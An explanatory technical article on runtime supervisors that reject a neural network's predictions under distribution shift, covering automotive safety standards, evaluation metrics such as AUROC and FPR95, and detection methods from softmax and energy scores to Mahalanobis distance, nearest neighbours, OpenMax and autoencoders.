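# Can training data and network internals limit a neural network's errors when conditions change?

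## What is a supervisor, and what does the hypothesis claim?

A supervisor is a component that runs alongside a neural network and accepts or rejects each of its predictions. Engineers add one because a network returns a prediction for any input, including inputs quite unlike the examples it learned from. Suppose a carmaker trains a network to tell cars, lorries and motorcycles apart in camera images of a sunny motorway, and a car using it then drives into fog. The network still returns a class, and the probability attached to that class may be as high as it was in the sun, even when the class is wrong. The supervisor is meant to reject such predictions before the car's other systems use them.

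Something similar has happened on real roads. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The system had a component that was meant to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver, which is roughly a supervisor with a human as the fallback. In these crashes, the component either missed conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants or warned the driver only just before impact. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation was still open on 2 July, when NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more data and said that the drivers may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions.

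### What the network learns

The network in the motorway example is a classifier, which maps an image to one of a fixed list of classes. It gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and training adjusts its weights until the correct class gets the highest score on most of the training images. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If a picture of a lorry produces logits of 6 for lorry, 2 for car and 1 for motorcycle, the powers are about 403, 7 and 3, and "lorry" gets a probability of about 0.98.

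Any other image that produces the same logits also gets 0.98, whether it shows a lorry, a bank of fog or a horse. The probabilities must add up to one across the listed classes, which don't include "none of these". Training also shapes the logits only for images like the training images. For other images, the logits are whatever the learned weights happen to give.

### How conditions can differ from training

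A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs or labels in operation and those in training. Fog, night and a blurred lens cause a covariate shift, in which the image of a lorry changes but its correct label does not, and the network can still classify it correctly. A horse on the carriageway is an example of novelty. It belongs to none of the known classes, so any prediction the network makes is wrong. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give a medical example of novelty: a network that recognises certain skin lesions receives pictures of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion.

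A supervisor needs to treat the two cases differently. It loses nothing by rejecting the horse, because the network could not have classified it correctly. But if it rejects every foggy picture, it discards correct predictions along with wrong ones, and a car that stops driving itself in even light fog is not very useful. Researchers often ignore this difference and sort their test images into just two groups: inliers, which they treat as coming from the training distribution, and outliers, which they treat as coming from elsewhere.

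### Handing over to a safe track

*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger et al., 2019) describes the version of the idea used here. While the car is driving, a supervisor continuously checks whether the input resembles the training data. When it does not, the supervisor switches the software to a "safe track", a simpler program written without machine learning that lets the vehicle keep operating in some reduced way. Engineers can review and certify such a program by conventional methods, which they cannot do with the network itself.

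During operation, the supervisor computes a number for each input, called the anomaly score, and rejects the network's prediction if the score is above a chosen threshold. One of the simplest scores is 1 minus the largest softmax probability, which is about 0.02 for the lorry above. Other scores use the image alone, or values from the network's inner layers.

The idea of switching away from a neural network when it performs badly is older than deep learning. Henriksson and colleagues cite 2007 work by Englund and Verikas on the ink feed of a newspaper printing press. A neural network controlled the press, and a traditional controller took over when the network's predicted output differed too much from the measured output. Sensors can measure the true result on a printing press, but a car has no such measurement of what an object ahead really is, so its supervisor has to work from the input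 and the network alone.

The same arrangement goes by several names. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) calls it "runtime monitoring" and lists it with formal verification and testing as one of several protections. Henriksson's group also uses "safety cage", and a related term appears in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026). That paper describes a design for automated vehicles with two monitors, one for the function and one for anomalies. When either monitor raises a flag, the vehicle starts recording data for its developers.

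Henriksson and colleagues asked whether a supervisor improves safety if it is also a deep network, a problem they called a catch-22. Their partial answer was that redundancy, in which two independently built components do a similar job, is a common technique in safety engineering. But that answer depends on the components being independent, and two networks trained on the same sunny pictures could well both fail in fog.

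### Why the question arose in car safety

ISO 26262, the car industry's established standard for software safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a program that crashes. A network that mistakes a lorry in fog for a car has not malfunctioned in this sense. All its code ran as written, but the function was not good enough for the conditions. Some techniques that ISO 26262 mandates also suit neural networks poorly. Henriksson and colleagues mention source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing, which do not carry over directly to a network whose behaviour depends on perhaps hundreds of millions of weights.

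A second standard, ISO 21448, fills the gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, meaning hazards from a function that works as built but falls short. It first appeared in January 2019 as a provisional specification, too late for the 2019 paper, which mentions it only in a footnote as the reference point for future work. A follow-up by Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), explains the standard's process. Engineers sort situations by whether they are safe and whether they are known. They then try to turn unknown hazards into known ones through analysis, and known hazards into safe situations through mitigation. Driving in an environment too unlike the training data is one such hazard. The group argued that the standard implies the process should end in a formal requirement to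 include a supervisor, but did not say that the standard itself demands one.

ISO published the full standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022. It applies to driving automation from level 1 (assistance with a single task) to level 5 (full automation) and explicitly excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. It is still the published edition, but ISO has marked it for revision. The second edition reached the working draft stage, and a study of the draft began on 3 July 2026.

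### The hypothesis and its condition

The hypothesis is a single sentence in the discussion section of the March 2019 paper. Henriksson and colleagues hypothesized that information from the training set and characteristics of the network can "limit the number of erroneous predictions" when the environment changes after training.

The paper later adds a condition on how supervisors are designed. A designer may use the training data, the network's parameters or both, provided that no "bias from the outlier set" gets into the supervisor. In the fog example, a designer who chooses the anomaly score and threshold by trying them out on a set of foggy pictures, and then tests the supervisor on those same pictures, learns little about how it will do in snow. The paper doesn't define what counts as bias. A strict reading bars the designer from using any outliers, while a looser one allows tuning on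 some outliers as long as the test outliers are different.

The paper aimed to establish a common way of comparing supervisors, not to prove these claims, because without one nobody could tell whether any supervisor worked. Its framework has four plots, seven metrics and six pairings of inliers with outliers, including handwritten digits against letters from many alphabets, a simulated sunny motorway against fog and against city streets, and real daytime driving against night and rain. As a demonstration, the paper tests two supervisors on three of the pairings, with results from middling to perfect. It explicitly does not yet claim to provide a tool fit for use in a safety case. Jens Henriksson continued to work on the subject for years. His doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), reports that supervisors reduced misclassifications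 in a series of experiments, but still recommends more testing in real-world scenarios.

By convention, the framework counts every prediction on an outlier as an error. This is right when a digit classifier is shown letters. But the simulated fog pictures were the ordinary motorway test pictures with fog added, and a classifier might well have labelled many of them correctly.

### Three readings of "limit"

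"Limit" is a loose word, and claims of quite different strength fit it.

The most modest claim is that a supervisor can catch enough wrong predictions that the ones it accepts have a lower error rate than the network had on its own. The wording about the *number* of errors is weak, because rejecting predictions can never increase that number. Tossing a coin to decide whether to reject each prediction would halve the errors on average, but it would also halve the correct predictions. The claim is therefore meaningful only if the supervisor does better than random rejection.

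Estimation requires more than rejecting errors. For example, after an hour of driving in fog, an engineer would need to work out, without any labels for that hour, that about 12% of the accepted predictions were wrong. A supervisor may reject many errors and still leave this figure unknown.

A safety engineer would most like to have a guarantee, which is an upper bound on the error rate, fixed in advance. For example, the guarantee might be that at most 1% of accepted predictions will be wrong, with a stated probability and under stated assumptions about how conditions may change. Unlike an estimate, which may turn out too low, the bound must hold with that probability whenever the assumptions are met. It must also be reasonably tight, since "at most 100%" is always true.

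The 2019 wording supports the rejection reading most directly. It gives no figure for the remaining errors and no probability that a limit would hold. The paper's metrics also fit this reading, because they all compare the supervisor's decisions with labels the tester already has.

### Measuring a supervisor

Ten invented inputs show how the usual metrics work. The network is again the one that classifies cars, lorries and motorcycles, and the rows are sorted from lowest to highest anomaly score.

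| Input | Group | Anomaly score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, sunshine | Inlier | 0.02 | Right |
| Lorry, sunshine | Inlier | 0.04 | Right |
| Another car, sunshine | Inlier | 0.07 | Right |
| Horse on the road | Outlier (novelty) | 0.10 | Wrong |
| Motorcycle, sunshine | Inlier | 0.15 | Right |
| Car, light fog | Outlier (covariate shift) | 0.22 | Right |
| Lorry, dense fog | Outlier (covariate shift) | 0.45 | Wrong |
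| Half-hidden lorry, sunshine | Inlier | 0.50 | Wrong |
| Fallen ladder | Outlier (novelty) | 0.55 | Wrong |
| Motorcycle, dense fog | Outlier (covariate shift) | 0.62 | Wrong |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the supervisor accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. With no supervisor, coverage is 100% and risk is 50%. With a threshold of 0.25, the supervisor accepts the top six rows, and the network is wrong only on the horse, so coverage is 60% and risk is about 17%. With a threshold of 0.08, risk falls to zero, but the supervisor accepts only three rows and refuses the other seven.

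Two metrics in the 2019 framework are points on this trade-off. The first is the coverage when the supervisor brings the risk back to its level on inliers alone. In this example, that level is one error in five, and the supervisor can accept six inputs before exceeding it, so the coverage is 60%. The second is the coverage when the supervisor rejects every outlier, which is 30% here.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the ranking of the anomaly scores, not on the network's predictions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier has a higher score than a randomly chosen inlier. Five outliers and five inliers make 25 pairs. The horse scores higher than three inliers, the two lower-scoring foggy vehicles score higher than four each, and the other two outliers score higher than all five. The outlier therefore has the higher score in 21 of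 the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A tie would count as half a pair, as in the formula in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). According to Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, an AUROC of almost 0.85 is good by the usual conventions.

FPR95 is the share of inliers that the supervisor wrongly rejects when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the outliers. With only five outliers, it must catch all of them, so the threshold must be below the horse's 0.10. At that threshold, the supervisor wrongly rejects two of the five inliers, or 40%. Some papers instead report the share of outliers that the supervisor accepts when it keeps 95% of the inliers, which is 60% in the table. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both versions in the literature under the same name, along with papers that don't specify which one they use.

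AUROC can also be computed by comparing wrong predictions with right ones, as *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) explains. With this grouping, the same ten scores rank 23 of 25 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A reader who sees "AUROC" in a paper therefore needs to know whether the task was finding outliers or finding errors.

Unlike AUROC, risk also depends on the mix of inputs. Half of the inputs in the table are outliers. If the threshold stays at 0.25 and each group behaves as it does in the table, the risk among accepted predictions is about 3% when outliers make up one input in ten and about 41% when they make up nine in ten. The supervisor, the threshold and the AUROC are the same in both cases, so an engineer who has measured them in the laboratory still does not know the error rate on the road. For this reason, evidence for the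 rejection reading is not evidence for estimation or for a guarantee.

### Why a good AUROC does not supply a threshold

A supervisor in a car needs one threshold, set before the drive. AUROC cannot provide that threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score in the table by 100 and adding 0.5 leaves the AUROC at 0.84, but the scores now lie between 0.500 and 0.507, so the old threshold of 0.25 rejects everything. In *Bounded AUKS*, a paper on finding defects in images of manufactured goods, Zhang and Du (2026) point out that the gap between the two groups of scores can be wide or negligible even when the AUROC is a perfect 1. If the gap is negligible, a small change in the camera or the light could move scores across the threshold.

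Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and added ODIN, a supervisor that rescales the softmax output and slightly perturbs the input. They set the threshold to reject 5% of inliers. The supervisor then missed about 4% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a set of varied photographs, 11% of those from LSUN, a set of scenes, and 51% of those from SVHN, a set of house numbers. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.90, which seems high for a supervisor that missed half of the outliers.

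They also tried choosing the threshold using a fourth set of outliers, CIFAR-100, which they kept out of the final test. The misses fell to 0.5%, 2% and 17%, but the supervisor now rejected about 20% of the inliers. They advise choosing the threshold either on inliers or on outliers kept out of the test, and then using the same threshold for every test set, since nobody can assume they know in advance which outliers will turn up.

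## How do training data and network internals become a warning score?

A supervisor can compute its anomaly score from the network's output, the features in its inner layers, or the input image alone. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, describe such supervisors as one-class classifiers. The training set gives the designer plenty of examples of normal inputs but none of unsafe ones, so the supervisor works from a description of normal inputs and rejects any input that fits it badly.

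Many of the original papers define a confidence score that is high for inliers. The scores below have the sign reversed where necessary, so a higher score always means a more suspicious input.

### The largest probability

The simplest supervisor uses 1 minus the largest softmax probability as its warning score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* for finding both errors and outliers. It needs no extra data or computation, since the network already produces the probabilities.

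The score rests on the assumption that a network spreads its probability over several classes when it is wrong, which is only loosely true. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class got an average probability of 91%, because the exponential in softmax turns a modest lead for one class into near-certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel relied only on how the probabilities ranked, and did not defend them as a measure of confidence. The top probability tends to be lower for wrong predictions and outliers than for correct predictions, even when all are high.

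The ordering fails when an outlier shares the features that the network uses to tell its classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to separate cars from trucks. If a dog matches some of the features the network uses for trucks, the network may label it a truck with high confidence. This can happen because the probability measures how clearly the evidence favours one known class over another.

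### Energy

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because it depends only on the gaps between them. Suppose the vehicle classifier gives one picture logits of 4 for lorry, 1 for car and 0 for motorcycle, and gives another picture 1, −2 and −3. The second picture's logits are all lower by 3, but the gaps are the same, so softmax gives both pictures the same probabilities.

| | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (1, −2, −3) |
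|---|---|---|
| Sum of the powers of e | 58.3 | 2.90 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Logarithm of the sum (log-sum-exp) | 4.07 | 1.07 |
| Energy | −4.07 | −1.07 |

A supervisor that uses the top probability cannot distinguish the two pictures. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that can:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) / T)

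Here fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i, and T is a constant called the temperature, which is 1 in the table. The sum is the denominator of softmax, so calculating the energy takes little extra computation. The picture with logits (1, −2, −3) has the higher energy, so it is more suspicious.

At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For the pictures above, that is −4.07 + 4 and −1.07 + 1, or about −0.07 both times. Inliers tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit than outliers, so adding the two cancels much of the difference. In an example with real images from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11.

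The energy score relies on training to make the logits larger for familiar images than for others. Liu and colleagues argue that the usual training loss lowers the energy of training images because it raises the logit of the correct class. But the loss is computed from the softmax probabilities, so if both pictures in the table show lorries, it is exactly the same for both. The loss falls as the correct class's logit rises further above the others, whatever the overall level of the logits. Training often produces large logits on familiar images, but a low loss doesn't require them.

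An outlier that strongly activates a few features can also have large logits, and it then gets an energy score like that of a familiar input. The energy score did better than softmax on most of the outlier sets in the 2020 paper, but softmax had the better AUROC on two of the six, textures and house numbers.

### ODIN

ODIN keeps the softmax score but changes the temperature and the image. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, describe the following steps:

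1. Run the image x through the network, divide every logit by a temperature T, often 1,000, and apply softmax. Call the largest probability S(x; T).
2. Compute the gradient of log S with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the top probability.
3. Move every pixel by a tiny amount ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
4. Run x′ through the network and take 1 − S(x′; T) as the anomaly score.

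The temperature changes which gaps between logits affect the score most. With logits (4, 1, 0) and a temperature of 1,000, the three probabilities are about 0.3341, 0.3331 and 0.3328. The small amount by which the top probability exceeds a third is nearly proportional to the *average* gap between the top logit and the others, here 3.5. At a temperature of 1, the gap to the second-highest logit matters most. Liang and colleagues give the example of a dog picture whose logit for "cat" is close behind "dog", while "car" and "truck" are far behind. With ordinary softmax, the dog's resemblance to a cat lowers the picture's score. At a high temperature, the large gap to "truck" also affects the score, and such gaps tend to be larger for inliers.

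Raising the temperature does not recover information about the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the two pictures in the table above still get identical scores.

The pixel changes raise the top probability of every image, but by different amounts. For a small ε, the logarithm of S rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for inliers, even when an inlier and an outlier start with the same score, so the pixel changes separate their scores. If ε is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and the separation gets worse.

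ODIN therefore assumes that the network's output changes more steeply, and its class scores are further apart, for the kinds of image it was trained on. This assumption is weak for new classes that resemble the training classes. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of images from the training classes, ODIN also accepted about four in five of the outliers. ODIN also requires a choice of temperature T and perturbation size ε, which they made using outliers.

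### Distance from the training features

The network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features in the layer before. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features in that layer, and a ten-class version reduces them to ten logits. A supervisor that uses the features therefore has more information than one that uses only the logits. The designer runs the training images through the trained network once and stores a description of their features. The supervisor then compares the features of each new input with that description.

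Guérin and colleagues found that supervisors work better if the designer leaves the training images that the network gets wrong out of the description. This makes sense if the aim is to catch errors, since a new image's resemblance to one the network misclassified is no reason to trust the prediction.

#### Mahalanobis distance

In a network with only two features, lorries in the training set might have a mean of 0 on both features, a variance of 4 on the first and a variance of 0.25 on the second, with the two features varying independently. New inputs with features (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2 from the lorry mean, but (0, 2) is more unusual for a lorry. The standard deviation is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, so (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0, 2) is four.

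The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. In the simple case, the squared distance is the sum of each squared difference divided by the variance of that feature:

- For (2, 0), it is 2²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 1.
- For (0, 2), it is 0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16.

Real features are correlated, so the full formula uses a covariance matrix S, which records how each pair of features varies together. For features h and a class mean m, the squared distance is (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m). In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean. To refine the score, they also change the image slightly, much as ODIN does, and take a weighted sum of the scores from several layers.

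The method assumes that the features of each class form a single bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian distribution) and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justified this by pointing out that classes with such clouds lead to exactly the softmax formula. But a network can also classify well with softmax when its features don't form such clouds, and Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might" follow the Gaussian form.

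Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for normality on the features of each class, and the features failed it. With thousands of images per class, such a test also detects small departures from normality, so the result does not show how much harm assuming normality does. In an extreme case, lorries seen from the front might form one cluster and lorries seen from behind another, with the class mean in the empty space between them. An outlier near that mean would get a warning score near zero, even though no lorry has such features.

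#### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each input with individual training images. They scale the feature vector of every training image to length 1 and store it. For a new input, the supervisor scales the features in the same way, computes the ordinary distance to every stored vector, and takes the k-th smallest distance as the anomaly score. When the lorries form two clouds, an input between the clouds is far from every stored image and gets a high score.

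The number k sets how many training images must lie near an input for it to count as familiar. With k = 1, a single odd training image is enough to make any input near it look familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. The method stores and searches the whole training set, but they point out that approximate search software can search even billions of images in milliseconds.

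Each feature vector is divided by its length, so the score compares only directions. For example, (2, 0) and (4, 0) both become (1, 0). The reasoning behind the energy score is nearly the opposite, because energy relies on overall size. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found the scaling important, along with training that packs each class closely together.

Nearest-neighbour methods require no assumption about the shape of the clouds, but they still work only if outliers lie far from the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats' features, and no measure of distance can separate them well.

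#### OpenMax

OpenMax, which is older than the methods above, compares a network's logits with the training data. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, treat the whole list of logits as a pattern. A picture of a hammerhead shark usually produces high logits for other sharks and large fish, and very low ones for birds and baseballs. An image of something else may produce a high logit for "hammerhead" without the rest of the pattern.

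Before the network goes into use, the designer averages the logit vectors of each class's correctly classified training images and measures how far each vector lies from that average. The designer fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest of these distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest. The fitted curve converts any new distance into a probability that the input is too far from the average to belong to the class.

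In operation, OpenMax reduces the logits of the highest-ranked classes, ten of them in the paper, according to these probabilities. It transfers the amount it has removed to a new class, "unknown", and applies softmax to the enlarged list. Suppose the vehicle classifier outputs (4, 1, 0), but the logits are so far from the usual lorry pattern that OpenMax keeps only a quarter of the lorry logit and leaves the others alone. The lorry logit falls to 1, "unknown" gets the remaining 3, and its probability is about 0.76. The supervisor rejects the input if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The paper's printed formula contains the complement of the Weibull probability, which would reduce the logits of typical inputs instead. The surrounding text describes the version given here.)

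Henriksson and colleagues wanted a single continuous score for their later comparison of supervisors, so for OpenMax, ODIN and plain softmax they used 1 minus the largest probability.

Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, the risk of giving a known label to an input far from the training data. Their proof limits the region in which the supervisor accepts inputs, but it doesn't limit how many of the accepted predictions are wrong, so it is not the kind of guarantee a safety engineer would want.

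OpenMax assumes that an unknown object disturbs the pattern of logits. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that it may not reject a shark of an unlisted species, which may produce almost the same pattern as a listed one. They therefore kept a threshold on the winning probability as a second check. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022), a successor, models the logits of each class directly, without using class averages.

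### Boxes and stored patterns

Computer scientists who work on program verification have used a record of the values that occurred in training instead of distances.

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the lowest and highest values that each feature takes over the correctly classified training images of a class. These ranges form a box for that class. In operation, the supervisor looks up the box for the predicted class, accepts the prediction if every feature is within its range, and rejects it otherwise. If the lorries in the two-feature example ranged from −5 to 5 on the first feature and from −1.2 to 1.2 on the second, the box would accept (2, 0) and reject (0, 2), in agreement with the Mahalanobis distance.

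The two methods give different results at other points. The corner point (5, 1.2) is inside the box even though its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 12, while (0, 1.3) is outside with a squared distance of only about 6.8. A box checks each feature separately, so it accepts combinations of extreme values that never occurred together in training. A single unusual training image can also move a whole side of the box outward.

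Henzinger and colleagues reduce the empty space by dividing the images of each class into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. They keep adding clusters until another one improves the fit by less than a set amount. Checking a box is fast because it takes only two comparisons per feature. By construction, the supervisor never rejects an image used to build the boxes. They also show that every rejection would be justified if no further image of a known class could enlarge the boxes. However, designers cannot confirm that the boxes are this complete, and even complete boxes would let through an outlier that falls inside the right box. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another kind of detector in parallel to catch such cases.

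The supervisor that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka describe in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) keeps even less information. Many networks use neurons that output either zero or a positive number. Writing 0 for a zero output and 1 for a positive one turns a layer's response into a string of bits. For each class, the designer stores every string produced by the training images that the network classifies correctly. The supervisor accepts a new input if its string differs from at least one stored string for the predicted class in no more than a chosen number of places. If the stored strings are 1101 and 1100, a new input with 1001 differs from the nearer one in a single place, so the supervisor accepts it if the chosen number is one but not if it is zero.

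The original version stored the strings in binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure that, according to Henzinger and colleagues, works only for layers with a few neurons. Later versions described in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* drop the diagrams and count the differing bits.

Comparing an input with stored activation patterns works only if unfamiliar inputs activate unfamiliar combinations of neurons. The patterns don't record how strongly each neuron responds, so an outlier that activates the usual neurons at ten times the usual strength looks normal. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation of Hidden Features* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that recovers some of this detail. It compresses each layer to a few features, divides each feature's range into intervals, and uses the training data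 to tabulate how often values in one layer occur with values in the next. An input counts as an outlier if its combination of intervals is very rare.

### Clipping the features

Sun, Guo and Li introduced ReAct in *ReAct* (2021) as a correction to the features, which the designer combines with one of the output scores. According to *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the motivation is that outliers often produce unusually large values in the last layer of features. Large features lead to large logits, which make an outlier look familiar to a supervisor that uses energy.

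ReAct clips every feature h at a limit c, replacing it with min(h, c). It then computes the logits from the clipped features with the network's own weights. The designer sets c from inliers, for instance at the 90th percentile of their feature values.

Suppose there are three features, the lorry logit is half their sum, and the clipping limit c is 2. A lorry with features (2, 1, 2) gets a logit of 2.5, and clipping changes nothing. An outlier with features (1, 1, 9) gets a logit of 5.5 before clipping, higher than the lorry's. Clipping reduces the 9 to 2, which lowers the outlier's logit to 2, below the lorry's.

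If an outlier produces features of ordinary size, ReAct clips nothing and leaves the underlying score unchanged. Clipping also affects inliers, since a limit at the 90th percentile alters a tenth of their feature values.

### Scores from the image alone

Some supervisors learn what the training images look like without using the classifier. The most common tool is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image to a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Training uses only the classifier's training images and adjusts the autoencoder to make each rebuilt image as close as possible to the original. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels.

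If a three-pixel image with brightnesses (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) is rebuilt as (0.25, 0.75, 0.5), the squared differences add up to an error of 0.005. If an unfamiliar image (0.9, 0.1, 0.9) is rebuilt as (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), the error is 0.41.

Reconstruction error works as an anomaly score if the autoencoder's compressed code can hold only the regularities of the training set, so that it distorts other images. It can fail for images that are easy to compress. A picture of dense fog, for example, is almost uniformly grey and has few edges to reconstruct. An autoencoder trained on detailed, sunny scenes may reconstruct it more accurately than a normal picture of traffic, and so give the fog a lower anomaly score.

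A variational autoencoder adds a probability model. Its encoder turns an image x into a range of plausible codes z, written q(z | x), and its decoder gives the probability p(x | z) of the image for any code. Before any image arrives, the codes have a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard bell curve. The likelihood of an image is the average of p(x | z) over all codes, which is too expensive to compute exactly, so designers use a lower bound on its logarithm:

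log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x | z) over q(z | x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The average is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well. The KL term, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, penalises images that need unusual codes. The anomaly score is the negative of the bound. Guérin and colleagues mention that Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) used a variational autoencoder to detect abnormal rain in simulated driving, a case similar to the foggy motorway.

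Generative models, the broader family that includes variational autoencoders, can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones, according to studies cited by Li and colleagues. The geometry of bell curves in many dimensions makes this less surprising. With 1,000 independent dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, the centre has the highest likelihood, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away from it, so a point at the centre would look nothing like a typical sample. Mondal and colleagues also call raw likelihoods unreliable and mention likelihood ratios as one alternative.

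Supervisors that use only the image also can't account for which conditions the classifier handles well. They give a foggy picture the same score whether the classifier works well in fog or fails completely. However, they are more independent of the classifier than supervisors that use its features, although they are still trained on the same pictures as the classifier.

### Which methods are still in use

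Most of these methods date from 2015 to 2022, but many are still current. Mondal and colleagues' February 2026 overview lists the largest softmax probability, ODIN, energy, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and ReAct among the prominent detectors. It also describes newer relatives of ReAct such as ASH, which sets small feature values to zero and can enlarge the rest. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the plain softmax score was still highly competitive, although they consider the whole approach mistaken. Applied work also uses nearest neighbours, for example *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025).

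The 2026 overview does not include OpenMax, boxes or stored patterns. Guérin and colleagues still included boxes in their 2022 experiments, and *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* covered both boxes and patterns in 2023.

### Setting the threshold from inliers

A designer who has no outliers can still choose a threshold. For example, the designer can compute anomaly scores for 1,000 sunny motorway pictures that the network did not train on, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the 950th. The supervisor then accepts 95% of these pictures. Sun and colleagues set their threshold on inliers in this way, as did Liu and colleagues. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* states the general rule that, for n reference images and a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position n(1 − α).

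The pictures used to set the threshold should be new to the network. Training images tend to get lower anomaly scores than new pictures of the same road because the network's weights were fitted to them. A threshold based on training images would therefore reject more than 5% of inliers in operation. With nearest neighbours, for example, the closest stored neighbour of a training image is the image itself, at distance zero.

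If later inliers come from the same distribution as the 1,000 pictures, the supervisor will wrongly reject about 5% of them, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points because the sample is finite. This holds for any anomaly score, even one made of random numbers.

The miss rate, however, can't be estimated from inliers, because it depends on where the outliers' scores fall. In the two-feature example, if the lorries' features follow a bell curve, 95% of lorries have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 5.99, so a designer would put the threshold there. Suppose the car could meet either of two kinds of outlier, one scattered around (0, 2) and the other around (2, 0), each in the same way as lorries scatter around (0, 0). The supervisor misses about 4% of the first kind and about 87% of the second, and more lorry pictures would not show the designer which kind the car will meet.

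The 5% applies only to correct predictions on sunny pictures like those in the sample. The supervisor may reject a much larger share of the foggy pictures that the network classifies correctly.

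## What have experiments with supervisors found?

In experiments, supervisors separate some kinds of outlier from inliers very well and fail on others, and their performance depends heavily on the network. Henriksson's group found this pattern in small experiments from 2019 onwards, and it still appears in benchmark results from 2026.

### A softmax supervisor on small photographs

To demonstrate their framework, Henriksson and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The network classified 91.9% of the test photographs correctly. They then mixed the 10,000 test photographs with 10,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet and used the softmax score.

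The AUROC was 0.857, but at a threshold that rejected 5% of the inliers, the supervisor detected only 28% of the outliers. At a threshold that detected 95% of the outliers, only 62% of the rejected images were outliers, which means the supervisor also rejected about 57% of the inliers.

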